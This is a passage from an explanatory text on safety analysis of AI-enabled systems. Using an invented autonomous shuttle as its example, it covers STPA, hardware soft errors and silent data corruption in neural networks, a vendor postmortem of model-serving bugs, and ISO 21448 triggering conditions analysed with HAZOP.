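The team does the same for the other rows. For brakes released too soon, it might find a scenario in which every part works as designed. The shuttle has stopped for a paper bag. The supervisor sees the bag on her screen and presses "proceed", which makes the planner ignore the object in front of it for a few seconds. Her video is delayed by one second, well within its specification, and in that second a man has stepped into the lane to pick up the bag. The detector puts a box around him and the lidar reports a solid object, but the planner follows the command,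 as designed, and the brakes release. The team has to change the command, for instance by having it lapse as soon as the detector reports a person, because repairing or improving any single part wouldn't help.

Finding such scenarios takes more imagination than the earlier steps. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) proposes a formal structure for scenarios, partly because new practitioners get stuck at this step and partly so that reviewers can look for gaps. Klein and colleagues use question templates for the same purpose. The team assumes the feedback is correct and asks why the controller would still act unsafely, then assumes the feedback is wrong and asks how that could happen.

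### When the controller is a learned model

The shuttle's planner is a hand-written program, so an analyst can read its rules and see where they go wrong. If the company replaced it with a network trained to drive, the table of unsafe control actions would still apply, since it describes only the planner's commands. The fourth step would be harder, because nobody wrote down the network's rules and its process model is spread over millions of numbers that no one can translate into statements such as "this is a post".

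In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) tested how much of STPA still works after this change by applying it to three systems. The first was a linear regression, one of the simplest statistical models, meant to warn doctors in the Netherlands of sepsis in premature babies before the doctors suspect it. The second was a reinforcement-learning program, which learns by trial and reward, that researchers in Canada are developing to set insulin doses in an artificial pancreas. The third was generative transformers that turn text into pictures, which some artists use for storyboards. They found that the four steps still worked with a few adaptations, which they wrote up as a guideline called PHASE for analysts with no training in system safety.

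The largest adaptation extends the analysis beyond the model to the process of developing it. Developers choose a model's data and architecture but do not control what it learns, so a diagram of the model alone contains few commands that anyone could change. Rismani and colleagues drew nine diagrams, three for each system, and some covered data collection and model development. In these diagrams, a data team is a controller and can act unsafely. For the sepsis warning, it could choose input variables that already reflect a doctor's suspicion. The model might then do well on past records but give no early warning. A common organisational cause across the three cases was missing feedback between teams, such as when developers train a model on a dataset that another group assembled at a different time.

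Extending the shuttle's diagram in this way turns up a similar flaw. The company's engineers retrain the detector, and their feedback is the trip log, which records hard braking. The log therefore includes false alarms, but not cases where the detector misses a person who stays at the kerb. If the engineers retrain only on what the log contains, the detector will become less likely to report people. The log will then show fewer hard stops, so the detector will seem to have improved.

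PHASE also requires the analyst to decide who controls whom. If doctors may ignore the sepsis warning, it is feedback to them, but if the hospital requires them to act on it, the model controls the doctors and an unnecessary warning becomes an unsafe control action. The diagram for the same software therefore depends on the hospital's policy. PHASE also covers a wider range of losses, which for the storyboard tool include losses of creativity and diversity. Rismani and colleagues recommend drawing on published lists of harms and consulting the people affected, because there is less agreement about what counts as harm from an image generator than from a plane crash.

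Stating the losses first can reveal that a model has the wrong target. *Concrete Safety for ML Problems* (Jatho, Mailloux and colleagues, 2023) applies STPA to the risk scores that many US states have doctors and pharmacists consult before they supply certain drugs. The stated aim was to reduce opioid addiction and overdose deaths, but the scores were built to reduce drug diversion, meaning illegal distribution or misuse of prescriptions. Jatho and colleagues conclude that trying to reduce diversion could work against the stated aim. Analysts conducting an FMEA with "predicts diversion" as the score's function would have had no reason to question that function.

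*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that applied STPA to systems with learned parts. Only two modelled the development process as well as the system in operation, and none examined the internals of the learned component. The paper proposes DeepSTPA, which adds control loops for data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment, and for the layers of the network. It demonstrates the method on automatic emergency braking by a reinforcement-learning program. One of the resulting unsafe control actions is a developer writing a reward function that leaves out a secondary goal, so that the program never learns to pursue it. Another is a network layer extracting too little information from the input because its settings are too coarse.

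Including the development loops is a clear gain, because a team can find and correct a wrong reward before training. The case for analysing layers is weaker. Some of the resulting requirements, such as more varied training data and a balance between trying new actions and repeating successful ones, are good practice that a competent developer would adopt anyway. DeepSTPA did better than ordinary STPA in the paper's comparison, but Qi and colleagues gave the ratings themselves, on scales such as "partially" against "comprehensively". They also rated their own method as slower and more difficult.

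The evidence for PHASE is similar. Rismani and colleagues checked their analyses against the literature and with experts. Such checks can show that a scenario is plausible, but not that it is likely or that the list is nearly complete. None of their cases was an agent, and the third step is especially hard to apply to agents. The shuttle's planner has a handful of commands, but a language model with access to a company's servers can issue any command the servers accept. A team would have to group the commands by effect, such as deleting data or changing permissions, or give the model a short list of tools and analyse those.

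### The road closures on Google Maps

The most fully documented case of STPA in software comes from Google, which first used the method in 2020. The software had no learned component, and all the accounts come from people who did the work or who promote STPA inside the company.

Google Maps needs data on road closures. An outside party supplies it as a snapshot, a file listing all current closures, and replaces the file as things change. A team designed a system that would compare each new snapshot with the previous one and send the differences to the map. Theo Klein, a site reliability engineer (one of the staff who keep Google's services running), recalls in the Google podcast *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein* that everyone who looked at the design approved it. Before anyone had built the system, he asked the developers for an hour and a half of their time.

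The team named three losses: loss of user trust, loss of the product's mission and bad publicity. The hazard was that Google Maps would not match the outside party's closures. In the control structure, a program called the snapshot differ commanded the creation and deletion of closures. One unsafe control action was the differ failing to create a closure that was in the snapshot but missing from the map. The team then asked how this could happen and found that it could arise over three successive snapshots.

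| Snapshot | Roads closed | Difference from the previous snapshot | Result on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I-95, 14th St. | (starting point) | Both closures shown |
| 2 | I-95, 14th St., 25th St. | Create 25th St. | The request fails, and 25th St. stays open |
| 3 | 14th St., 25th St. | Delete I-95 | I-95 reopens, and 25th St. still stays open |

The closure of 25th Street is in both the second and the third snapshot, so the differ finds no difference and never resends the request. Its process model assumes that the map matches the previous snapshot, which is false once a single request has failed. If the closure is for a parade, Google Maps will send drivers into it until the parade ends. Comparing each snapshot with the closures actually on the map would fix this, and a later diagram in the tutorial by Klein and colleagues adds this feedback.

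Klein and colleagues sum up the case as "No component failed," but in the podcast Klein describes the trigger as a web request that fails, with no retry or with all its retries used up. Requests between computers fail routinely, though, and each program would have done exactly what its design document specified, both before and after the failed request. The design flaw turned a temporary fault into a permanent error. An FMEA with a row for "the request to create a closure fails" might also have found the flaw, if the team had followed the effect as far as the third snapshot. Nobody ran one, so the case shows that STPA caught something a design review had passed, but not whether the older methods would have caught it.

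The developers asked for more sessions. In the podcast, Klein says the work took five engineers about 27 hours in total, including the repairs, which consisted of rewriting the design document. The team found seven design flaws, three of them in the first 90 minutes, after analysing about a fifth of the control structure. The tutorial gives 26 engineer-hours and estimates that finding the flaws after launch would have taken "O(months)", meaning on the order of months. Klein (2025), in *Mapping a Better Future with STPA*, likewise claims to have saved "months of costly rework". The months are an estimate of work that never happened, so comparing them with the recorded hours as a ratio would give a false precision. Still, it is easy to believe that rewriting part of a document took less work than rebuilding a running service would have.

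A second Google case did end in an outage. One of the company's programs reduces the computing quota of internal services that don't use their full share. In 2021 it received wrong usage figures for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. The system delayed the reduction for several weeks so that someone could object, but it notified nobody, and the reduction took effect. The program had followed its rules throughout. Google's article uses the outage to explain STPA but does not establish that the analysis came first, so the case doesn't count as a prediction. Google's engineers had studied the quota calculation closely, but had studied how the usage figures reached the program much less. The article describes this as a common pattern in Google's systems, where STPA has found hundreds of scenarios, with each analysis taking a few engineer-weeks.

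### Interactions, probabilities and the diagram

The case for STPA rests on the limits of studying parts one at a time. Leveson and Thomas say this works only if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as in the whole, and are not subject to feedback loops, and if their interactions can be examined in pairs. A relay in a simple circuit comes close to meeting these conditions, but the supervisor, the video delay and the "proceed" command do not. A diagram from INCOSE, an association of systems engineers, makes a related distinction between unreliable and unsafe. A detector that misses a man in the lane is unreliable, but it doesn't make the shuttle unsafe if the lidar reports him. The man with the paper bag is in danger even though all the shuttle's parts are reliable.

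Part of the dispute is about the word "failure". Leveson and Thomas use it to mean that a component departs from its requirements. A careful FMEA team would define it as anything that falls short of what the system needs. By that definition, the lander's leg sensors failed when they signalled a touchdown in flight. A good FMEA could have included a row for this, since "unintended" is on the car industry's standard list of failure types. To fill in the row, the team would have needed to know when the software started to read the sensors, which is information about another component. STPA requires the analyst to ask for that information, whereas in an FMEA whether anyone asks depends on how curious the team is.

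An analyst using STPA asks in which contexts an action would be unsafe, but has to come up with the contexts without the method's help. Leveson and Thomas describe a car rental company in the US state of Washington that fitted its cars with an anti-theft device, which disabled any car that moved with its engine off. The device disabled the company's cars on the local ferries, where they moved with their engines off. None of them could drive ashore, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analyst using STPA would have asked when disabling a car is unsafe, but someone would still have had to think of ferries.

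Two replies to STPA's advocates are stronger. One is that the method produces no probabilities and so can't rank its findings by importance, even though the lists can be long. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a language-processing system that searches managers' weekly reports for risks affecting several customers of the Aerospace Corporation, a US research organisation for space programmes. They counted 69 scenarios behind unsafe control actions (their own breakdown adds up to 83) and 86 others, and proposed over 100 remedies, more than any company will carry out at once.

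Leveson and Thomas answer that probabilities make sense for events that follow a stable statistical pattern, and that the behaviour of software and people does not follow one. The invented precision of the risk priority number is a reason to distrust such figures, but a team without them still has to choose which scenarios to deal with. The method as taught at MIT aims to deal with every scenario. In the podcast, the Google engineers say they instead consider how many ways a scenario can arise and, above all, how much it would cost to prevent. This is practical for a map, but on the shuttle it would put an expensive repair for a frequent danger behind a cheap repair for a remote one. Article 9 of the EU's AI Act requires testing against probabilistic thresholds, so a provider subject to it will in any case need figures from another source.

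The other reply is that the results depend on the diagram. The team checks each command in the diagram against the four types of unsafe control action, so if it leaves out the "proceed" command, it will never ask when that command is unsafe, however thorough the rest of the analysis. Holthaus, in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google*, reports that a typical control structure there has 10 to 15 boxes, and that choosing the right level of detail was a major challenge to teach in a two-day workshop. Most people who attended a later three-day course on the whole method did not go on to analyse their own systems. Jatho and colleagues consider STPA much more limited by the experts who take part than a conventional safety analysis is. Rismani and colleagues say that drawing every relationship as command and feedback leaves little room for people who make decisions together.

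These limits are hard to reconcile with some of the claims made for the method. The Google tutorial describes its output as a comprehensive list of all the ways a system can suffer a loss, but Klein says in the podcast that his colleagues rarely have time to finish an analysis and usually complete about 20% of it. Finding seven flaws in a fifth of a control structure in 27 hours is a good result, but the other four-fifths may have contained more.

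Some teams combine the two methods, as Qi and colleagues found in a study of mobile robots. The shuttle team could add the "proceed" scenario from STPA to the fault tree under "the planner gives none", beside the frozen program. It could then look for a rate for each event. Makers of brake parts have long experience of leaks, but nobody yet knows how often a supervisor will press a button at the wrong moment.

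## From hardware faults and computing limits to wrong outputs

Engineers can measure the rate of chip errors in a laboratory and use it for the hardware faults in a fault tree. But most chip errors never affect the detector's boxes and scores, so engineers also have to find out which ones do.

### One flipped bit

Cosmic rays produce neutrons in the atmosphere, and a neutron that hits a chip can turn a stored 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Engineers call this a soft error because it leaves the chip undamaged. Suppose the shuttle's detector keeps its numbers in a common 16-bit format, with one bit for the sign, five for an exponent e and ten for a fraction f. These normally represent the number

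±(1 + f/1024) × 2^(e − 15).

Each layer of the network passes intermediate results, called activations, to the next. One activation is 0.5, which the chip stores as e = 14 and f = 0. The effect of a bit flip depends on the bit's position.

| Bit that flips | New value |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5005 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | 32,768 |

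The next layer multiplies the activation by a weight, one of the numbers fixed in training, and adds the product to hundreds of others. An error of 0.0005 disappears in the sum, and an error of 0.25 usually does too. Many networks also set negative values to zero, keep only the largest value in each patch of the image, or rescale a whole layer, and any of these steps can remove an error. An error that remains matters only if it shifts a box or moves a score across the planner's threshold. But a value of 32,768 outweighs everything the network adds to it, and the detector may then miss the woman at the kerb or draw boxes where nobody is standing.

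The effect of a flip also depends on where it occurs. A flip in a multiplier corrupts one calculation, so it affects at most one image and is usually harmless. A flip in a stored weight affects every image until the computer reloads the network. A flip in the logic that schedules the work can corrupt many results at once.

Li, Hari and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, look back on experiments in which they flipped single bits in a simulated accelerator (a chip built for neural networks) running four image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits tended to change the answer, while flips in the sign and fraction bits did not. Combining their results with later studies, they estimate that about 0.1% to 1.6% of faults change a network's output. Engineers call such a change silent data corruption when it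 goes undetected.

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with each number so that it can repair one flipped bit. If two flip, it detects the error and stops the program. It does not protect the circuits that do the calculating, but a range check catches some of their errors. The makers record the smallest and largest activation in each layer on representative images, widen the range by 10%, and treat anything outside it as an error. The check would flag 32,768 but let 0.75 pass, which is acceptable because small errors rarely matter. In experiments by Li and colleagues, such checks caught 92.5% of the faults that would have changed the answer.

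### Injected faults and neutron beams

Most of these percentages come from fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause faults and compare the output with that of a clean run. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) distinguishes three levels at which faults can be injected: a weight or activation in the network's program, the result of a single instruction on the graphics processor (GPU), or a register inside a simulated chip. The last is the most realistic and by far the slowest. *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks* (Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues, 2022) cites an estimate of 480,000 hours, about 55 years, for a circuit-level study of one matrix multiplication.

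Engineers can instead test the real chip in a neutron beam. Facilities in Britain and the United States produce beams with neutron energies similar to those in the atmosphere, but with hundreds of millions of times as many neutrons. Engineers run the network on the chip in the beam, compare each output with the correct one, and restart the computer when it crashes. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues kept errors below one per 1,000 runs so that two neutron strikes would hardly ever occur in the same run.

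*Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* (2020) describes how to convert such a count into a natural rate. Suppose a chip gives 100 wrong outputs while 100 billion neutrons pass through each square centimetre, which takes about eight hours in the beam. That is one wrong output per billion neutrons. At sea level, about 13 neutrons cross a square centimetre every hour, so the chip would give 13 wrong outputs per billion hours. Engineers write this as 13 FIT, for "failures in time".

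Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues irradiated two Nvidia GPUs while they ran object detectors and an image classifier. Crashes and hangs, which a timer can detect, were more frequent than silent errors in every configuration. The team called a silent error critical if it changed what the network detected or how it classified an image. On the older GPU, error-correcting memory reduced silent errors by only 14% to 22%, although it reduces them about tenfold in plain matrix multiplication. Many of the errors it repaired would not have affected the network.

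The memory protection did not reduce the critical errors. For one detector, their share of all silent errors rose from 8% to 61%. Together with the 21% fall in the total, this implies about six times as many critical errors with the protection as without it. The paper does not discuss this increase, and its size is hard to believe. Some rise in the share makes sense, because the memory repairs isolated bit flips but not faults in the scheduling and calculating circuits, and those faults corrupt whole blocks of results.

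The same study compared fault injection with the beam, running the object detector YOLOv3 on the newer GPU. The team injected 2,000 faults of each of four kinds: a single flipped bit, one random value, random values across a group of 32 parallel calculations, and zeros across such a group. The mixture of all four produced 3.53 times as many critical errors as single flips alone in 16-bit arithmetic, and 8.66 times as many in 32-bit. The mixture came very close to the beam result, so testing with single flips alone had greatly underestimated critical errors.

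The team injected faults only while the detector processed images that had already led to critical errors during the beam tests, which makes the agreement less impressive. The agreement also covers only one detector on one chip, and it concerns the share of faults that become critical, not how many faults occur. The study is stronger evidence against relying on single bit flips than for using the same mixture of faults on another chip.

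### From raw upsets to a rate for the shuttle

With these measurements an analyst can estimate a rate for the vehicle. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the shuttle's computer has 5,000 FIT of raw upsets, that 2% of them change the detector's output, and that 10% of the changed outputs matter to the shuttle:

5,000 × 0.02 × 0.10 = 10 FIT,

or one dangerous event in 100 million hours. A fleet of 1,000 shuttles, each running 4,000 hours a year, drives 4 million hours a year and would expect 0.04 such events, or one in 25 years.

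ISO 26262 sets a target for random hardware failures at its strictest safety level, ASIL D. The chip maker Texas Instruments (2020) gives the target as at most 10 FIT. Renesas, another chip maker, gives it as less than 10 FIT for the electronic system, averaged over the system's working life. The detector's computer would therefore use up the whole allowance, leaving nothing for other electronics that serve the same safety function.

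Each factor is open to doubt. If the team found the 2% by flipping single bits, and this understated the dangerous errors by the same factor of 8.66, the rate would be 87 FIT and the fleet could expect an event about every three years. The 10% depends on how long an error lasts, which depends on whether the flips mostly hit passing calculations or stored weights. The 5,000 is difficult to look up. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues publish only relative rates, to protect commercially sensitive information, and *Estimating Silent Data Corruption Rates Using a Two-Level Model* also gives only relative rates. The shuttle's makers would have to ask the chip's supplier or pay to test the chip in a beam.

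In the original experiments, reported in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues (2017) projected that an accelerator without protection could exceed the target failure rate by orders of magnitude. Some of the small memories that speed up these chips by holding numbers for reuse raised the rate more than a hundredfold. Hardening the most sensitive storage cells in the calculating circuits cut those circuits' failure rate by a factor of 100 and took about 20% more area. But the target covers only hardware failures, so meeting it does not prevent errors caused by the low sun.

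### Language models and corrupted training

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and each token becomes input for the next, so a single wrong token can corrupt everything after it. Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three models with roughly 4 to 9 billion parameters and tested them on 13 sets of questions and tasks. Accuracy fell by up to 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and 5.01 points on mathematics and programming. Every run contained a fault, so these figures measure the loss when a fault occurs, not the loss a user would notice on ordinary hardware.

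Flipping the highest exponent bit again reduced accuracy the most. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model answered 84% correctly without faults, 63% with that bit flipped, and at least 80% with any other bit flipped. Faults in the last three or four layers were more harmful than faults in earlier layers, because few layers remained to dampen them. On multiple-choice questions the first token determines the answer, so a fault after that token made almost no difference.

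The wrong output is usually text, but not always a plausible falsehood. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) lists incoherent text, drifting meaning and answers that break off. Huang and colleagues also saw a DeepSeek model switch from English to Chinese.

They tested several protections, including a checksum, which uses sums of the numbers entering a matrix multiplication to predict what the results should add up to, then compares that with the actual total. Applying it to about 31% of the multiplication work prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from injected faults. Real defects may be harder to catch. Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, tried checksums on faulty computers and found that the checksums did not detect the errors reliably. The researchers think repeating the calculation is probably the best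 solution.

Ma and colleagues took 15 faulty computers that a cloud company had withdrawn from service after they failed its tests. They paired each with a healthy computer and trained identical models on both, using software that made any two healthy machines give exactly the same result. Three of the 15 showed no errors when the team compared the calculations layer by layer. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong. The errors often came in bursts, unlike the steady scatter that random bit flips would produce.

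When the team trained models from scratch, the loss (the error measure engineers watch during training) looked the same on healthy and faulty machines, but the models' weights drifted apart. After further training on question-answering tasks, models from most faulty machines still scored about as well as those from healthy ones, and their answers differed no more than if the team had shuffled the training data. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training for one task, and the finished model scored zero, against 91% for its healthy counterpart. The loss also jumped on two other machines, but this happened earlier and the training recovered.

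Such errors are not rare in large training runs. Ma and colleagues cite Meta's count of six interruptions from silent data corruption in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, and Google's estimate of one event every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. Meta's figures work out at roughly 290 FIT (failures per billion hours) per GPU, counting only detected errors. This average is misleading because a chip with a hidden defect produces errors repeatedly under certain loads or temperatures, while other chips may never produce any. In a fleet of shuttles, the risk would be concentrated in a few vehicles.

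Two studies from 2026 look for protection that takes less computation than repeating everything. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, look for signs of a harmful update and then repeat only the latest training step. This worked on models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, found that faults in one part of the attention calculation, where the model works out which earlier tokens are relevant, caused lasting deviations. Repeating that part, along with two other measures, kept training close to normal under injected faults and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Given what happened to the checksums, both methods need testing on defective machines.

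For the shuttle, corruption during training would be worse than corruption on the road, because every vehicle would receive the same damaged weights and error-correcting memory would preserve them.

### Late results, coarse numbers and dirty sensors

A computer can also give a wrong output because it has too little time. Suppose the detector needs 80 milliseconds per image and the camera sends one every 100. On a hot day the chip slows to 60% of its normal speed to avoid overheating, and each image now takes 133 milliseconds. If the images wait in a queue, the delay grows by 33 milliseconds with each one. After two seconds the boxes arrive half a second late, so they are correct for the street as it was but not as it is now. If the program skips images instead, the boxes stay current but there are fewer of them. Overload can have the same effect, and it may come at a bad time, when the street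 is crowded, because many detectors compare candidate boxes with one another and take longer when there are more of them.

Makers often speed up AI components by storing numbers less precisely. This typically causes errors in borderline cases, where rounding moves a score across a threshold. If scores come in steps of 0.02, for example, a person's score of 0.507 becomes 0.50, and a planner that acts only on scores above 0.50 does not respond to that person.

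Lower precision can also limit the effect of a flipped bit, since an 8-bit integer has no exponent. Huang and colleagues used 8-bit integers in one type of layer in the Phi model. On one set of science questions, accuracy with a fault rose from 81.76% to 83.01%, but accuracy without a fault fell from 85.20% to 84.39%. On these figures, the change raises average accuracy only if a fault occurs in more than about 39% of runs, and hardware with that fault rate would be taken out of service.

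Finally, the network may calculate perfectly on bad input. The rows below apply this to the shuttle.

| Condition | What the sensor supplies | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Mud on part of the camera lens | A dark patch | No box for a person behind it |
| Raindrops on the lens | A blurred image | A misplaced box or a low score |
| Camera repeats its last image | The street as it was | A confident box where the person no longer is |
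| Dirt on the lidar's window | No returning pulses from one direction | No object reported there |
| Spray or exhaust in front of the lidar | Reflections from droplets | A solid object in an empty lane |
| Lidar knocked out of line | Correct distances, wrong directions | A person in the lane reported outside it |

The repeated image is particularly dangerous because the picture is sharp and the scores stay high. A counter in each image would reveal the repetition. The dirty lidar needs a different remedy. An open road may also return no pulses, so the planner must be able to distinguish "nothing there" from "no data".

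### Three bugs at Anthropic

The compiler, the program that translates a network into instructions for a particular chip, can also introduce errors. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes one such case and two other faults that degraded the company's Claude language models in August and September 2025, none of them caused by the models' weights.

The first bug sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts, which gave worse answers. From 5 August, it affected 0.8% of requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company distributed requests across servers sent more of them to the wrong ones, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16%. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. If a user's request went to the wrong server,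 their next request was likely to go there too.

The second was a wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers, or obvious syntax errors appeared in code. Huang and colleagues also saw a stray foreign word after flipping a bit, so the symptom alone doesn't identify the cause.

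The third bug involved both precision and the compiler. Claude calculates a probability for each possible next token and picks from the likely ones. The model calculated these probabilities in 16 bits, but the compiler converted some of the operations to 32 bits. This mismatch sometimes led to different results for which token was the most probable, and that token could then drop out altogether. Anthropic added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025 it corrected the precision problem and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a second defect, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens. For some configurations this method returned completely wrong results, and the failure could depend on which operations had run before it or on whether an engineer had switched on debugging tools. Anthropic does not give the share of requests that either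 of these two bugs affected.

Users began to complain in early August, but the company did not start investigating until late that month. Its evaluations had not shown the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and partly because the results were too noisy. Suppose, for example, that a test has 1,000 questions, the model normally answers 80% correctly, and a misrouted request has a 40% chance of a correct answer. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the expected score falls by 0.3 points, while the score's standard error is about 1.3 points. If 16% are misrouted, the expected score falls by 6.4 points, which is easy to see, but only if the test questions pass through the same routing as users' requests.

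Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong. Each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the complaints did not point to a single cause. Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working installations from broken ones, and said it would continuously run quality tests on the systems that serve its users.

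## From operating conditions and gaps in training to error rates

Even when the chip, the compiler and the camera are all working properly, a detector can miss the woman at the kerb, for example because a passing lorry has just thrown up spray from a puddle. A neutron beam test gives a single rate for chip errors, but no laboratory test can do that for these misses, because their rate depends on where and when the shuttle runs. The engineers have to find out which conditions cause misses, how often the shuttle will meet each one, and how often the detector errs in it.

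### From functional insufficiency to triggering condition

ISO 21448, the road vehicle standard, covers two forms of functional insufficiency. In an insufficiency of specification, the requirements do not include the right behaviour. ISO's 2021 draft gives the example of a vehicle that cannot handle uncommon road signs because of gaps in its specification. In a performance insufficiency, the requirement is right but the component does not meet it, as when the detector has to report everyone at the kerb and misses people behind spray. Either form leads to hazardous behaviour only when combined with a triggering condition, which here is the spray. Dirt on a sensor's cover also falls under ISO 21448, according to *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), whereas a failing sensor circuit falls under ISO 26262.

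Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, summarise the steps for assessing a vehicle's safety. Engineers first ask what dangerous things the vehicle could do, and set aside behaviour that is harmless or that people can generally control. For the rest, they set an acceptance criterion, the level of remaining risk they will tolerate. They then search for insufficiencies and triggering conditions that could produce the behaviour. If the design needs changing, they change it and start again. Otherwise they test the known scenarios, look for unknown ones in long drives on real roads, and decide whether to release the vehicle. After release, they keep checking whether their risk estimate was right.

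The standard sorts scenarios by whether the team knows about them and whether they can lead to hazardous behaviour. Spray starts out as unknown and hazardous. It becomes known when someone lists it or a test driver encounters it, but this doesn't make the shuttle safer. It remains hazardous until the team changes something, for example by having the planner slow to 8 km/h whenever the wipers are on, and tests show that the change works.

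*A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (Patel, Jung and Khatun, 2025) describes the goal as reducing the risk from known and unknown hazardous scenarios. A team can deal with the known ones individually. For the unknown ones, it needs evidence that the vehicle is sufficiently unlikely to encounter one, as ASAM's *Automotive Industry Insights* describes the aim. The standard suggests that makers of highly automated vehicles break down a risk limit for the whole vehicle into performance figures for its components, but *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) criticises it for being vague about how to do this.

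### Guide words for light, weather, objects and sensors

Analysts can list conditions using the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the 1970s that is common in the process industries. *Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) explains that HAZOP looks for deviations in the main parameters of a process rather than failure modes. Analysts combine each parameter with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask what the combination could mean. In a chemical plant, "more" with "pressure" might suggest a blocked outlet. For the shuttle's camera, the parameters describe the light, the air, the objects in view and the sensor.

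| Parameter | Guide word | Triggering condition | Possible wrong output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light: intensity | More | Low sun shines into the lens | No box |
| Light: direction | Where else | A shop window reflects someone across the street | A box where nobody stands |
| Air: particles | More | A lorry throws up spray | No box, or one that comes late |
| Object: contrast | Less | Grey coat in front of a grey wall | A score too low for the planner to act on |
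| Objects: distance between them | Close | A crowd leaves the station | One box for several people |
| Sensor: exposure time | More | The camera keeps its shutter open longer at dusk | A misplaced box around a blurred cyclist |

The number of combinations grows quickly, and the result depends on who does the analysis. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) likewise notes that a related method for software depends on the analysts' creativity. Learned components add another problem. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) notes that HAZOP assumes trouble arises only from deviations from the intended design, but a low sun can cause trouble even though it is a normal street condition. The analysts therefore have to read "more light" as more light than in the training photographs, so they need to know what those photographs contain.

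### CV-HAZOP and what followed

*CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) built such a list for computer vision in general. The team followed the light from its source through the air to the objects, and then through the lens and the electronics to the algorithm. Anything that lost information counted as a "visual hazard", which corresponds roughly to a triggering condition. Their model of this path had seven places where information could be lost, described by 52 parameters. Pairing each parameter with each of 17 guide words gave 884 combinations. At least three people worked through each place before the group compared results. The exercise took nine experts a year, according to a short account by Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger, and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations because one combination can have several meanings.

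An entry is only a guess until someone shows that the condition makes an algorithm perform worse. Zendel and colleagues tested this on stereo vision, which estimates distance by matching points in the images from two cameras. Six experts judged that 289 of the entries applied to stereo vision and 552 did not, and they could not settle the other 106 from the images alone. They then looked for the 289 in three public test sets. Even KITTI, a set of 194 pairs of street images, contained only 76 of them, about a quarter.

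Next they outlined the affected areas in the images and ran six stereo algorithms. On two sets of indoor scenes, the error rate inside the outlines was 1.15 to 1.97 times the rate for the whole image, depending on the algorithm and the set. On KITTI it was 1.05 to 2.23 times the whole-image rate. Randomly placed boxes of the same size had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the small size of the areas does not explain the difference.

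The KITTI figures are the least reliable. Their true distances come from a laser scanner, and reflections, transparent surfaces and very dark materials disturb the scanner as well as the algorithms. The scanner supplied a true distance for 46% of all pixels but only 37% of those inside the outlines, so the reference data were sparser where the experts expected the most errors.

The experiment supports the list by showing that the listed conditions are difficult. But the six algorithms were hand-designed, so the result may not hold for neural networks. The experiment also doesn't show whether the list omits other difficult conditions. Testing that would require starting from the algorithms' worst errors and counting how many the list covers.

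Later work extended the idea without closing that gap. In *Analyzing Computer Vision Data* (2017), Zendel applied a tailored checklist to five well-known sources of stereo images and found that images with listed conditions tended to be harder for nine algorithms. The list had more than 1,000 entries by his 2023 dissertation, *Test data for dependable computer vision applications*.

WildDash, a collection of difficult driving images, provides a similar test for neural networks. It has 70 validation and 156 test images in ten groups, according to *Robust Semantic Segmentation with Ladder-DenseNet Models* (2018). *Simultaneous Semantic Segmentation and Outlier Detection in Presence of Domain Shift* (2019) used it to report a separate loss of accuracy for each condition, such as a dirty windscreen, underexposure or particles in the air. If the groups are equal in size, each has about 16 test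 images, enough to expose a severe weakness but not to measure a small error rate. Average accuracy on such a difficult set is also a poor guide to accuracy on an ordinary drive. Its successor, WildDash 2, contains scenes chosen because they are likely to make an algorithm fail, according to *Weakly supervised training of universal visual concepts for multi-domain semantic segmentation* (2022).

*A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) proposes replacing the experts' guesses with simulation. AI agents write scenarios, and a scenario counts as a triggering condition only if the simulated vehicle violates a safety constraint, which is a stricter criterion than an expert's opinion. But the scenarios consist of objects at positions on a coordinate grid, so the method suits narrow passages and hidden obstacles better than glare.

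### Why an average error rate misleads

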